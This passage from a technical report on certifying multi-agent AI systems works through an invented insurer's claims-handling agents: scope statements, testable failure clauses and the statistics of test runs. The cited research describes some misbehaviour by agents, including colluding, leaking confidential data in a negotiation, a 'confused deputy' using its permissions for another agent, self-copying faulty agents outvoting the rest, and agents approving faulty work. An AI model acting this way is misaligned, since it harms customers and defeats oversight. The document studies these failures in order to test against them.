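- tools, code execution, outside communications and connected systems
- identities, credentials, permissions and delegated authority
- sub-agents, interaction between agents and orchestration
- points where a person must approve an action or take over
- limits on money, time, rate and volume
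- monitoring, incident response and recovery
- the live environment and the outside companies it depends on

AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a deployment has appropriate controls. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, but its argument is sound. The model supplier's tests cannot show whether the hypothetical insurer applied its payment limit to each claim or to each payment.

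Some of these entries need more than a name. "Human approval above $2,000" does not specify who approves, what they see or what happens if nobody answers. In the invented team, the handler sees the original invoice and the policy wording alongside the proposed amount, and an unanswered request waits indefinitely. For prompts, the insurer can record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone edits the text. An assessor can then check that the live prompt matches the tested one without the insurer having to publish it.

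Setting limits also requires calculating the total exposure they allow. AIUC suggests measuring exposure partly by the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make. With a limit of $2,000 per claim, a team that settles 400 claims a day could pay out $800,000 before anyone reviewed its work. The invented insurer therefore caps automatic payments at $100,000 a day.

### Changing agents and changing models

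A list of agents is not enough to define a system whose agents can create other agents. Yang and colleagues point out that the population of such a system can change during a run, which undermines any claim about the share of faulty agents it can tolerate. Suppose a system decides by vote and counts as robust while fewer than a third of its agents are faulty. It qualifies if it has four agents and one is faulty. If the faulty agent then starts four copies of itself, five of the eight agents are faulty and can outvote the rest.

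The insurer would have to certify a rule for creating agents rather than a fixed list of them. The rule should specify which agents may create others, how many can exist at once, what they inherit and when they shut down. One useful restriction is to give a new agent only permissions its creator already has. The team's pooled capabilities then stay the same, so Spera's check gives the same result however many agents there are. However, the check would not catch ten copies that each pay the same invoice, so the assessor should also test the system with the maximum number of agents.

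Agents can also leave or join partway through a job. A server may fail while the records agent is checking a policy, and the replacement agent may have no information about the claim. The scope statement should state which agents must be present for work to continue, how a replacement proves its identity and how the system cancels the old agent's permissions. It should also specify what happens to anything the old agent wrote to shared records. In the invented team, an agent that stops responding cannot be replaced mid-claim, and the claim goes to a handler.

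A supplier's silent update is harder to control because the insurer may not notice it. If the insurer requests a model by its general name, the supplier can switch that name to a newer version at any time. Requesting a dated version is safer, although the supplier might still adjust the filters around the model and will probably retire that version eventually. AIUC suggests that firms keep a record of their providers' obligations to notify them of changes, but AIUC-1's requirement on vendor due diligence lists only data handling, personal-data controls, security and compliance, and does not mention notice of model changes.

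Even a contractual duty to give notice works only when the supplier thinks a change is worth announcing. The insurer can also run the same set of old claims every day and compare the results, which will catch large changes but not small ones. With 50 claims, a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6% means about three errors instead of one or two, which could easily be chance. If the supplier offers neither dated versions nor notice, an assessor can only report how the system behaved on the days of the test.

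### What an assessor can certify in each governance tier

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum level of governance that the interacting agents can be assumed to share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents interact through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

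| Tier | Example built on the invented insurer | What an assessor could certify |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Its own four agents settle a claim | The whole system, within a stated operating envelope |
| Federated governance | Its agents book jobs with repairers' agents on a shared platform | Each member's agents and the platform, against the shared rules; the whole only if every member gives access |
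| Open environment | Its agent negotiates with unknown agents on the internet | The insurer's own agents, under stated assumptions about the others |

The entries in the right-hand column depend on what an assessor can inspect and rerun. With singular governance, one organisation can hand over all the records and let the assessor deliberately cause failures. On a shared platform, no member can do this for the others, and Reid and colleagues expect new failures there because the members' incentives differ. For example, a repairer's agent might follow every rule and still push prices up. The platform's operator would be the natural holder of a certificate for the whole system, provided its rules required members to keep traces and take part in joint tests.

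In an open environment, an assessor could still certify a narrow claim, for example, that the insurer's agent never agrees to pay more than $2,000, whatever the other side sends. The assessor could check the code that enforces this limit and test the agent against many simulated counterparties. A claim that negotiations will end fairly would depend on agents that nobody in the assessment controls.

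For the invented team to belong to the singular tier, the insurer's scope statement should treat all incoming email as untrusted and forbid the correspondence agent from negotiating. That agent writes to repairers, who may now use agents to reply, and the insurer can't tell from the email address whether a person wrote the message. If the insurer later lets the correspondence agent bargain over repair prices, the certificate for the four agents will not cover the system they form with a repairer's agent.

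### Who decides what counts as the agent

A vendor that wants an easy certificate has a reason to draw a small boundary around the system. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, objects that AIUC-1 leaves the term "AI agent" undefined. Vendors can therefore choose which agent they submit, along with its tools, data flows and deployment context. A vendor of the invented claims team, for example, could submit only the correspondence agent and then advertise a certified claims product.

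AIUC's 2026 material addresses part of this criticism. In its reply to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC defines an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. It separately defines an "agentic system" as the whole arrangement in which one or more agents operate, including their orchestration, permissions and human oversight. By these definitions, the correspondence agent would be one part of a larger agentic system. AIUC also says it bases its scoping on capabilities, architecture and deployment context.

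AIUC proposed these definitions for the Board's glossary, but none of the AIUC-1 requirements in the July 2026 release defines an agent or requires a vendor to include every agent its product depends on. The scoping method determines which requirements apply to a system, and the reply contains no rule for auditors to reject a system whose boundary the vendor has drawn too narrowly. AIUC has therefore addressed much of the vocabulary problem, but the vendor apparently still chooses what to submit.

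A recent certificate shows why buyers should read the scope. KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to earn AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers one named platform, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests. Someone who read only the headline could assume that KPMG's other agents had passed too. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, and warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually leaves out what the buyer uses.

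A multi-agent standard could reduce the vendor's discretion with a rule based on interaction. The assessor would start with the agent that the vendor wants to certify, add every agent that can affect it or be affected by it, and repeat this for each added agent until no more qualified. The assessor would trace these effects through messages, shared records, joint decisions and delegated actions. In a company where many agents use the same calendar, this rule could include nearly every agent, so the assessor would have to allow some exclusions. The vendor would list each exclusion, give a reason for it and describe what can still cross the boundary.

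### A scope statement for the invented team

Under that rule, all four of the invented insurer's agents go into one scope. Their statement could read as follows.

| Item | Entry for the invented claims team |
|---|---|
| Responsible organisation | The insurer, which controls all four agents (singular governance) |
| Task | Settle home-insurance claims for water damage, up to 400 a day |
| Agents | Orchestrator, records agent, assessment agent, correspondence agent |
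| Models and prompts | One dated version of one supplier's model for all four agents; a hash of each prompt |
| Links | Orchestrator to and from each other agent; records agent to and from correspondence agent |
| Messages | Forms with fixed fields, including the source of each fact and the name of any approver |
| Decisions | The assessment agent sets the amount; a handler settles disagreements |
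| Memory | One shared file per claim; no memory carried between claims |
| Membership | Closed; no agent may create or admit another; if one stops responding, the claim goes to a handler |
| Permissions | Only the records agent reads the customer database; only the assessment agent orders payments; only the correspondence agent sends email |
| Human approval | A handler must approve any payment that takes a claim's total above $2,000; no answer means no payment |
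| Daily limit | $100,000 in automatic payments, after which every payment needs approval |
| Oversight | A central log of all messages and tool calls; a program that scans outgoing email for other customers' data |
| Outside parties | Customers and repairers, by email and upload only; the agents treat everything they send as untrusted |
| Exclusions | Handlers' phone calls, which the log does not capture; the supplier's training of the model, which the insurer cannot inspect |
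| Conditions for relying on the certificate | The live system matches this statement; automatic payments stop if the supplier changes or withdraws the model, until the insurer has retested the team |

A claim for storm damage would fall outside this envelope even if the agents could handle it. AIUC recommends that a firm revisit its decision to deploy and the assurance conclusion before expanding use in this way.

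The insurer would probably not publish the whole statement, since a detailed map of links and permissions could help an attacker. It could give customers the task, the limits and the exclusions, and keep the prompt hashes and the full list of permissions in a confidential annex for the assessor. The public part still has to name all four agents and the $2,000 limit so that customers can tell which decisions the certificate covers.

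## Writing requirements that can be tested

The scope statement identifies the system the assessor examines, and the requirements state how that system must behave. A requirement is useful only if a test could show that the system violates it. "The claims team is robust" does not meet this condition, because no test result would contradict it. "The team handles lost messages gracefully" is better because it names a problem, but the tester would have to decide what counts as graceful after seeing what happened.

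### The form of a clause

A testable requirement specifies six things: the conditions, the disturbance, the outcome the system must reach, the time limit for reaching it, how often the system must succeed, and the confidence required in that success rate.

The conditions come from the operating envelope. The invented insurer's team might recover well when handling one claim at a time but badly at 400 a day, so the clause has to state the workload. The disturbance should be something a tester can cause on purpose, such as deleting a message. A person or a program should be able to check the outcome without relying on the agents' own account, because failed runs often finish without any clear error signal, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems.

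The clause needs a time limit because, without one, the assessor could not count a team that has quietly stopped working on a claim as having failed. It needs a rate because results vary by chance between runs. The confidence is how sure the assessor must be that the true rate reaches the threshold, and it helps determine how many runs the test needs.

Most outcomes should allow the team to give up safely by passing the claim to a member of staff. But a team that passed every claim to staff would satisfy every such clause, so the requirements also need a minimum for baseline runs, such as settling 85% of ordinary claims without help.

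### Where the list of disturbances comes from

The insurer can begin with its own incidents and its scope statement. Any link between agents can drop a message, and any approver can fail to answer. Published lists of failures are useful for problems the insurer has not yet had.

Much later work builds on the list that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They derived the categories from traces instead of choosing them in advance. Expert annotators studied 150 traces and refined the definitions until they mostly agreed with one another, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then applied the finished list to more than 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

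The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. System design issues include agents disobeying the task specification. Inter-agent misalignment includes failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. The task verification category covers stopping too early and approving faulty work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these categories to three places where a check can go: the task and role given to each agent, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the joint result. Written requirements can include clauses for the same three places.

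The list works better as a source of disturbances than as a set of pass-or-fail rules. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied it to agents running on three newer models and found that incorrect verification, where an agent approves faulty work, best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% and 50%. A requirement that banned incorrect verification would therefore fail many successful runs.

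The labels are also uncertain. *MAESTRO* gave three additional language models the same outputs and the same definitions of failure, and the models sometimes disagreed about the cause. Some failures also don't fit the list. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the agents' estimates gathered around a midpoint, a pattern that didn't cleanly match any single failure mode. The published frequencies describe the frameworks in the sample and could be quite wrong for a claims team.

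A larger gap concerns agents that work for different people or organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 2,500 runs of such agents and identifies 20 failure modes, including misrepresentation, leaks and collusion. No agent in these runs went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. The invented insurer controls all four of its agents, so the finding may not fully apply to it, but it would be unwise to assume that the assessment agent will catch a mistake by the records agent.

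Policy guidance has moved in the same direction. Scientists, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 made "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, meaning resilience to failures that arise from interaction between agents, such as coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades. Under the principle, developers should set rules for delegation and shared context, and work out how errors could spread, build up over time or affect several agents at once through a shared component. Deployers should test for behaviour that appears only when agents interact. The principle sets no thresholds, so a system cannot fail it as written, but each of these error patterns suggests a disturbance to introduce in a test.

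Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is more concrete. It describes six failure modes:

- cascading errors, which later agents accept and build on
- communication failures
- monoculture collapse, where agents on similar models share a blind spot
- conformity bias, where agents fall in with an apparent consensus
- deficient theory of mind, where an agent misjudges what the others know or will do
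- mixed motives, where agents pursue goals that conflict

In its hypothetical cascade, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K, and other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for the larger number. In another example, a grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and a communications agent tells the public that power is back. The follow-up by Reid and colleagues adds failures of authority and oversight, including the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its permissions on behalf of another agent that lacks them.

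An assessor can turn failures like these into things to do to the invented team.

| Reported failure | Source | Disturbance for the invented team |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to ask for clarification | Cemri and colleagues | Remove the incident date from the claim that the orchestrator forwards |
| Ambiguous wording | *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* | Have the records agent report "covered" when the policy covers leaks in general but excludes this one |
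| Leaking one customer's data to another | Reid and colleagues | Submit claims from a landlord and a tenant for the same leak |
| Confused deputy | Reid and colleagues | Have the correspondence agent tell the assessment agent to pay |
| Finishing while a request is outstanding | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Delay the records agent's answer until the assessment agent has started work |

### Contracts checked against traces

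With thousands of runs, a program has to do most of the work of deciding whether each run met the clause. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes writing requirements as "contracts", which are conditions that a program can evaluate as true or false on the trace. A step contract applies to one action, such as a payment order, and a trace contract applies to the whole run or to everything up to a given point. Its traces also record each agent's role and evidence. The program can report the first step that broke a contract, and testers can replay the run from there.

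They offer three templates:

- Verify before acting: a verification step must come within the last *h* steps before any action with outside effects.
- Least privilege: an agent may call only the services on its list, with permitted parameters.
- Progress: a count of unfinished work must fall at least once in every *w* steps unless the run ends. The count could add up open subtasks, pending approvals and active retries.

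They add a containment rule for injected faults. If a fault occurs at step *t*, the trace must show that the system detected it at a step *t′* no later than *t + w* and took corrective action by step *t′ + w′*. The final result must also satisfy every contract that applies to it. Suppose a message disappears at step 12, with *w* = 3 and *w′* = 5. The system has until step 15 to detect the loss. If it does so at step 14, it has until step 19 to retry, replan or call for help.

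Two of these definitions need changing for the invented team. The containment rule counts steps, but if all four agents are waiting for the lost message, nobody takes a step and the deadline never arrives. A clause about lost messages therefore needs a limit in minutes. An agent that keeps opening and closing retries makes the count in the progress template rise and fall forever, which satisfies the template without making progress. Requiring the count to reach a new low would catch this, but it would also raise false alarms when a claim involves more work than expected.

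Paduraru and colleagues keep contract failure separate from task failure, and a standard should probably do the same. If the invented team pays the right amount on a $3,000 claim without the handler's approval, it has completed the task but broken a contract. If it follows every rule but underpays by $100, it has failed the task without breaking a contract, unless one covers the amount. A single combined score would not show which kind of failure had occurred.

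Contracts work best for facts that a program can look up. Whether an email explained a refusal clearly is a matter of judgement. A language model could judge this, but the assessor would then need to report how often it agreed with people. The framework is also still a proposal, since Paduraru and colleagues gave definitions and metrics but had not yet reported an empirical study of whether contracts catch the failures that matter.

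### Prescribing controls or prescribing outcomes

A contract can require either a control, such as "every handoff uses a form with fixed fields", or an outcome, such as "missing information never leads to a wrong payment". Requiring an outcome leaves the insurer to decide how to achieve it.

Controls take less work to check than outcomes. An assessor can read the form and the code that rejects incomplete ones in an afternoon, whereas measuring the outcome takes many runs. A prescribed control also gives a small firm something definite to build. There is some evidence that agents need the structure. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, verification happened only where the surrounding protocol forced it. Reid and colleagues rate fixed-field handoffs among the most effective technical investments for an organisation that runs all its own agents.

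A required control can be present and still do very little. A form with every field filled in can contain the wrong figures. A mandatory verification step doesn't help if the verifier approves faulty work, which was common in the failed runs described above. A rule that two models must agree can also fail, because both can give the same wrong answer. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Outcome clauses avoid these problems and don't tie the standard to today's designs.

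But outcome clauses can miss bad conduct. In one negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, two agents filed the same $24,000 settlement, and it passed all ten outcome checks even though the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information. A system could similarly satisfy "The right person received the right amount" while emailing a customer's address to a stranger. An outcome clause also has to cover what the system must not do while reaching the result.

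Whether the standard should state an outcome or prescribe a control probably depends on how often the disturbance occurs and how bad the result could be. Lost messages are frequent and mostly recoverable, so the standard can state an outcome and let the insurer choose how to achieve it. A huge unauthorised payment should be so rare that a reasonable number of tests could not show whether an outcome requirement had been met. In that case, the standard should prescribe the control and require a test that tries to defeat it.

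### How severity sets the threshold

Aviation and functional safety both set stricter targets for failures with worse consequences. For large aircraft, guidance in the United States and Europe limits catastrophic failure conditions to about one per billion flight hours, hazardous ones to about one per ten million, and major ones to about one per 100,000. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the engineering of systems that protect people from dangerous machinery. It has four levels for protective functions that operate only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown valve. At the lowest level, the function may fail between one in ten and one in 100 of the times it is needed, and at the highest, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

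The shutdown valve is the better model for the clauses here, because both concern what happens once something has already gone wrong. The calculation is simple:

harmful results per day = disturbances per day × share of disturbances that the system fails to contain

Suppose the hypothetical records agent passes on a wrong figure in one claim out of 200. At 400 claims a day, that makes two wrong figures a day. If the team contains 90% of them, the insurer makes a wrong payment about every five days. If it contains 99%, the insurer makes one about every 50 days. An insurer that can tolerate one such error every 50 days would therefore require 99% containment in the clause. That is only at the upper edge of the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508.

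Thresholds should depend on whether an error can be reversed as well as on the size of the loss. The insurer can correct a wrong payment of $100 but cannot recall a customer's medical details once it has emailed them to a stranger. The threshold can also be looser for a wrong result that staff will see before it takes effect. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) apply this last idea in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. They define four levels of autonomy, from agents that only make suggestions to agents that act and report afterwards, and require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. They present this as a design rule and leave engineers to choose the numbers.

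### When nobody can list the tasks in advance

The main objection to borrowing such targets is that a failure rate applies to a particular set of tasks and conditions, and for many agent systems nobody can define that set. Aircraft designers can describe in considerable detail the conditions an aircraft will meet. An agent's instructions may include goals such as "escalate appropriately", which Mirto and colleagues describe as partial and dependent on context. Its surroundings also include outside services and people who react to it. If next year's tasks differ from the tested ones, the measured rate may be a poor guide to how often the system will fail on them.

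Even requirements that are already listed are hard to cover with tests. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 test scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare and compared them with 125 requirements from regulations. Their best method used a structured map of each industry's rules and covered 48.3% of the requirements, while scenarios built around imagined users covered 33.1%.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target is a weaker precedent than it appears, because it applies to failure conditions of aircraft systems, and the software standard DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software. The standard instead sets five levels, which require more rigorous development and testing as the possible consequences of failure get worse. One reason is that testing can't establish such low rates directly, since a single system would have to run for more than 100,000 years to accumulate a billion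 hours.

The objection is decisive against a certificate that promises one harmful error in a billion claims, but much weaker against one that promises 99% containment of a named disturbance within a narrow operating envelope. The invented insurer handles only small water-damage claims, and last year's files show roughly what those look like. The certificate can state that the rate applies to that mix of claims, and the insurer can check each month whether the mix has changed. Some limits also hold for tasks that nobody foresaw. For example, the payment service can refuse any unapproved payment above $2,000, whatever the agents were trying to do.

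### Four clauses for the invented claims team

The following clauses share these conditions. The live system matches the scope statement and handles 400 claims a day, drawn from last year's water-damage claims. The tester causes one disturbance per run. The assessor needs 95% confidence that the true rate is at least the stated rate. In baseline runs, the team must settle at least 85% of claims without help.

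1. Lost message. When a message between two agents fails to arrive, the team must settle the claim correctly or pass it to a handler within 15 minutes, in at least 95% of runs. In no run may it pay the same invoice twice.
2. Wrong intermediate result. When the records agent passes on a wrong figure for the customer's share of the cost, the team must correct it or pass the claim to a handler before any money leaves, in at least 99% of runs.
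3. Stalled loop. When the records agent and the correspondence agent have exchanged six messages without changing any field in the claim file, the team must stop the exchange and pass the claim to a handler within five minutes, in at least 95% of runs.
4. Unauthorised payment. When the assessment agent orders a payment that would take a claim's total above $2,000, and no handler has approved it, the payment service must hold the money until a handler does, in every run. The service must enforce this limit in ordinary code that no agent can change.

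The ban on double payment in the lost-message clause covers a case that the insurer's limits miss. Suppose the assessment agent orders a $900 payment and its message to the orchestrator is lost. The orchestrator sends the request again, and the assessment agent orders another $900. The total is $1,800, so the $2,000 limit does not stop the second payment.

To test the wrong-figure clause, the tester could change the customer's share from $250 to $25 after the records agent has looked it up. On a $1,400 invoice, the team would then pay $1,375 instead of the $1,150 it owes. The other agents may well accept the wrong figure, so the insurer would probably meet the clause by having the payment service check the customer's share against the policy database, although the clause allows other methods.

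A stalled loop could begin with a customer who has changed her name since buying the policy. The records agent asks the correspondence agent to confirm the name on the invoice, the correspondence agent asks which name is on file, and the exchange continues. The clause defines a lack of progress in terms of the fields in the claim file, so that a program can recognise it however the messages are worded.

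For the unauthorised payment, the tester should also try an expired approval, an approval for another claim, and a false note of approval in the claim file. Deliberate attackers will think of other methods, and their starting positions need separate clauses. The team fails the clause if even one unapproved payment gets through. Passing every run would still not prove that the limit always holds, so the clause also prescribes the control. The assessor would read the payment service's code and include that evidence with the test results in the assurance case, the structured argument behind the certificate.

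## Choosing measures and the number of test runs

The clauses for the invented claims team specify how often it must succeed and how confident the assessor must be. To check whether the team meets them, the assessor has to choose what to calculate from the results and how many runs to do. A system that never works can get a perfect score on a poorly chosen measure, and an unsafe system can pass by luck if there are too few runs.

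*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. For the invented insurer, the clauses define failure and the scope statement sets the operating envelope. The measures and the number of runs determine how strong the evidence is.

### Four measures of an agent's reliability

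The most developed set of measures comes from Princeton University. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures for AI agents, drawing on how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability. Four of them are directly relevant to the clauses. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

- Outcome consistency = the mean, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed
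- Fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ baseline accuracy, with a maximum of 1
- Compliance = tasks without a rule violation ÷ all tasks
- Harm severity = 1 − the mean severity of violations, over the tasks that have one

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in every run, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five, and 0 if it succeeds in half. To measure fault robustness, the tester runs the same tasks with and without deliberate faults, such as a tool that times out.

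Compliance counts broken rules even when no harm follows, as when an agent skips an identity check but the caller is genuine. Harm severity weights each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and counts only the worst one in each task. The name is confusing because a high harm severity score means little harm.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to apply the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used only the 26 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. Each agent tried each task five times.

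Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. Most models handled faults well, but some did noticeably worse when the tester reworded the instructions. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which would worry an insurer.

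The study tested single agents without attackers and lists multi-agent reliability as future research. An assessor therefore can't use its results to predict how the invented team would perform. Stronger models have also come out since May. The formulas are easier to reuse than the results, because an assessor can count the whole team's success or failure on a claim as they would a single agent's.

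### How each score can mislead

A system that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, since (2 × 0 − 1)² is also 1. The least accurate agent in the Princeton table completed only 16.7% of its tasks, but it had the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15 agents (0.80) and a perfect score for fault robustness. Assessors should never accept either score without also seeing the success rate.

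The consistency score also depends on the number of runs. A task that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the score would average 0.2 over many such tests. With 50 runs, it would average 0.02. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs per task. The tests also have to use the same version of the formula, because Princeton University corrected an earlier version that gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

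Fault robustness is a ratio, so it doesn't show the success rate a system started from. A fall from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, and so does a fall from 100% to 90%. At 400 claims a day, the faults would cause 20 extra failures a day in the first case and 40 in the second. The first system would be unacceptable whatever its ratio, because it fails on half its claims even without faults.

A ratio from a small test is also imprecise. Suppose the invented team settles 90 of 100 claims in baseline runs and 81 of 100 with faults. The score is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 1.01, so the faults may have made no difference.

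The testing program can also raise the score. Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the testing program itself then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of calls ended in a lasting fault. Those retries may explain much of the near-perfect fault scores. A certificate should state how many faults reached the agents.

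Compliance also needs the success rate beside it, since a team that passed every claim to staff would break no rules.

The harm severity score can get worse as a system gets safer, because it averages over violations only. Suppose the invented team breaks a rule in ten of 1,000 claims. Nine violations are minor and have a weight of 0.25 each. In the tenth, which has a weight of 1, the team emails a customer's medical details to a stranger. The mean weight is (9 × 0.25 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.325, so the team scores 1 − 0.325 = 0.675. If the insurer then fixes the nine minor problems, only the leak remains, so the mean weight rises to 1 and the score drops to 0.

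### Success on every repeated run

An average success rate doesn't show whether the team treats identical claims alike. If the team pays a claim correctly for nine customers but wrongly rejects the same claim from a tenth, the nine correct payments don't help the tenth customer.

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two measures for repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and the second, pass^k, is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If a programmer can pick the best of several attempts, pass@k is a fair measure. The insurer can't choose among attempts because it settles and pays each claim once, so pass^k suits it better. For the invented team, pass^8 is the chance that eight customers with the same claim would all get the right result.

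It is tempting to calculate pass^8 by raising the average success rate to the eighth power. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that for a single task this holds only if the runs are independent. For a set of tasks, it also fails when some are harder than others. Suppose the invented team succeeds every time on half its claims and 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 90%, and 0.9⁸ is about 43%. But the correct method is to work out each half separately and then take the average:

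pass^8 = ½ × 1⁸ + ½ × 0.8⁸ = 0.5 + 0.084 ≈ 58%

The shortcut makes this team look less reliable than it is and hides that all the failures come from one half of the claims. The insurer could send that half to staff and let the agents handle the rest.

Real agents show the same pattern. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one run but only 25% on all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent that attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 19.3% of single runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 (13.8% of the 87) all five times, and a benchmark with one run per task would not have shown which 12.

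Newer models still have the problem on some kinds of work. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one group of tasks, and the best reached 11%. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task on either all three attempts or none.

To estimate pass^8, the assessor needs at least eight runs of each claim. If nine of ten runs succeed, the assessor counts the ways to pick eight of the ten. There are 45, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate for that claim is 9 ÷ 45 = 20%. Estimates for single claims are rough, but their average over many claims is useful.

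### How many runs support a claim

A clean test record does not prove that a system never fails. It limits how often the system can plausibly fail, and the limit depends on the number of runs. If a system failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent runs would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. After 299 clean runs, an assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the assessor needs 2,995 clean runs, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also calculates. For a limit f, the general formula is:

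clean runs needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up

Dividing 3 by the limit gives the approximate number of runs needed if none fail. Any failure means the assessor needs more runs to support the same claim. The table gives the numbers for 95% confidence.

| Success rate to support | With no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (the lost-message and stalled-loop clauses) | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
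| 99% (the wrong-figure clause) | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |
| 99.9% | 2,995 runs | about 4,740 runs | about 6,290 runs |

The table omits the clause on unauthorised payments. That clause requires success in every run, so it relies on the prescribed control as well as on tests.

The smallest test, which allows no failures in 299 runs, is often a poor choice for the insurer. A team that really fails 0.5% of the time, half the rate the 99% requirement allows, would pass it only about 22% of the time. Allowing up to three failures in 773 runs supports the same claim and raises the team's chance of passing to 46%. An insurer that expects to be close to the limit should plan for a longer test.

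Everyone should agree on the plan before the first run. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying software trained by trial and error, suggests starting with a few runs and adding more only while a pass still looks possible. This saves money because the number of runs needed rises steeply as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. However, every extra look at the results gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck, so a plan with several stages has to set the stages in advance and require stronger evidence at each one.

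The plan must also define what counts as one run. For the invented team, a run is one claim from first report to final email. If the assessor counted messages instead, and each claim involved 40, eight claims would be enough to reach 299. Kaur gives a real example of this confusion. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

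### Why repeats of the same claim count for less

These numbers assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same claim are not independent. If the invented team misreads a certain invoice once, it will probably misread it again. Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ. A repeat is as informative as a new claim when ρ = 0, and adds nothing when ρ = 1 because it always gives the same result as the first run.

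Suppose the assessor writes 30 scenarios, runs each ten times and sees no failures in the 300 runs. A standard correction, called the design effect, shows how much the repetition costs. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

The 300 runs carry about as much information as 300 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 55 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from about 1% to about 5%, so the team no longer meets the wrong-figure clause.

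Kaur warns that using the corrected number in this way is only a rule of thumb, and recommends a "beta-binomial" model, which lets each scenario have its own failure rate. In this example, that model gives a limit of about 3.4%. The two methods give quite different limits, so a standard should name the one to use. Both limits are several times higher than the 1% that a simple count gives.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the correlation for seven collections of agent runs, many of which include attempts by different agents at the same task. It was between 0.25 and 0.81 in six of them, and the seventh held only 21 runs. In the worst case, 520 runs of 13 computer-terminal tasks gave about as much information as 30 independent runs. For the single agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*,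 the correlation between repeats was 0.78.

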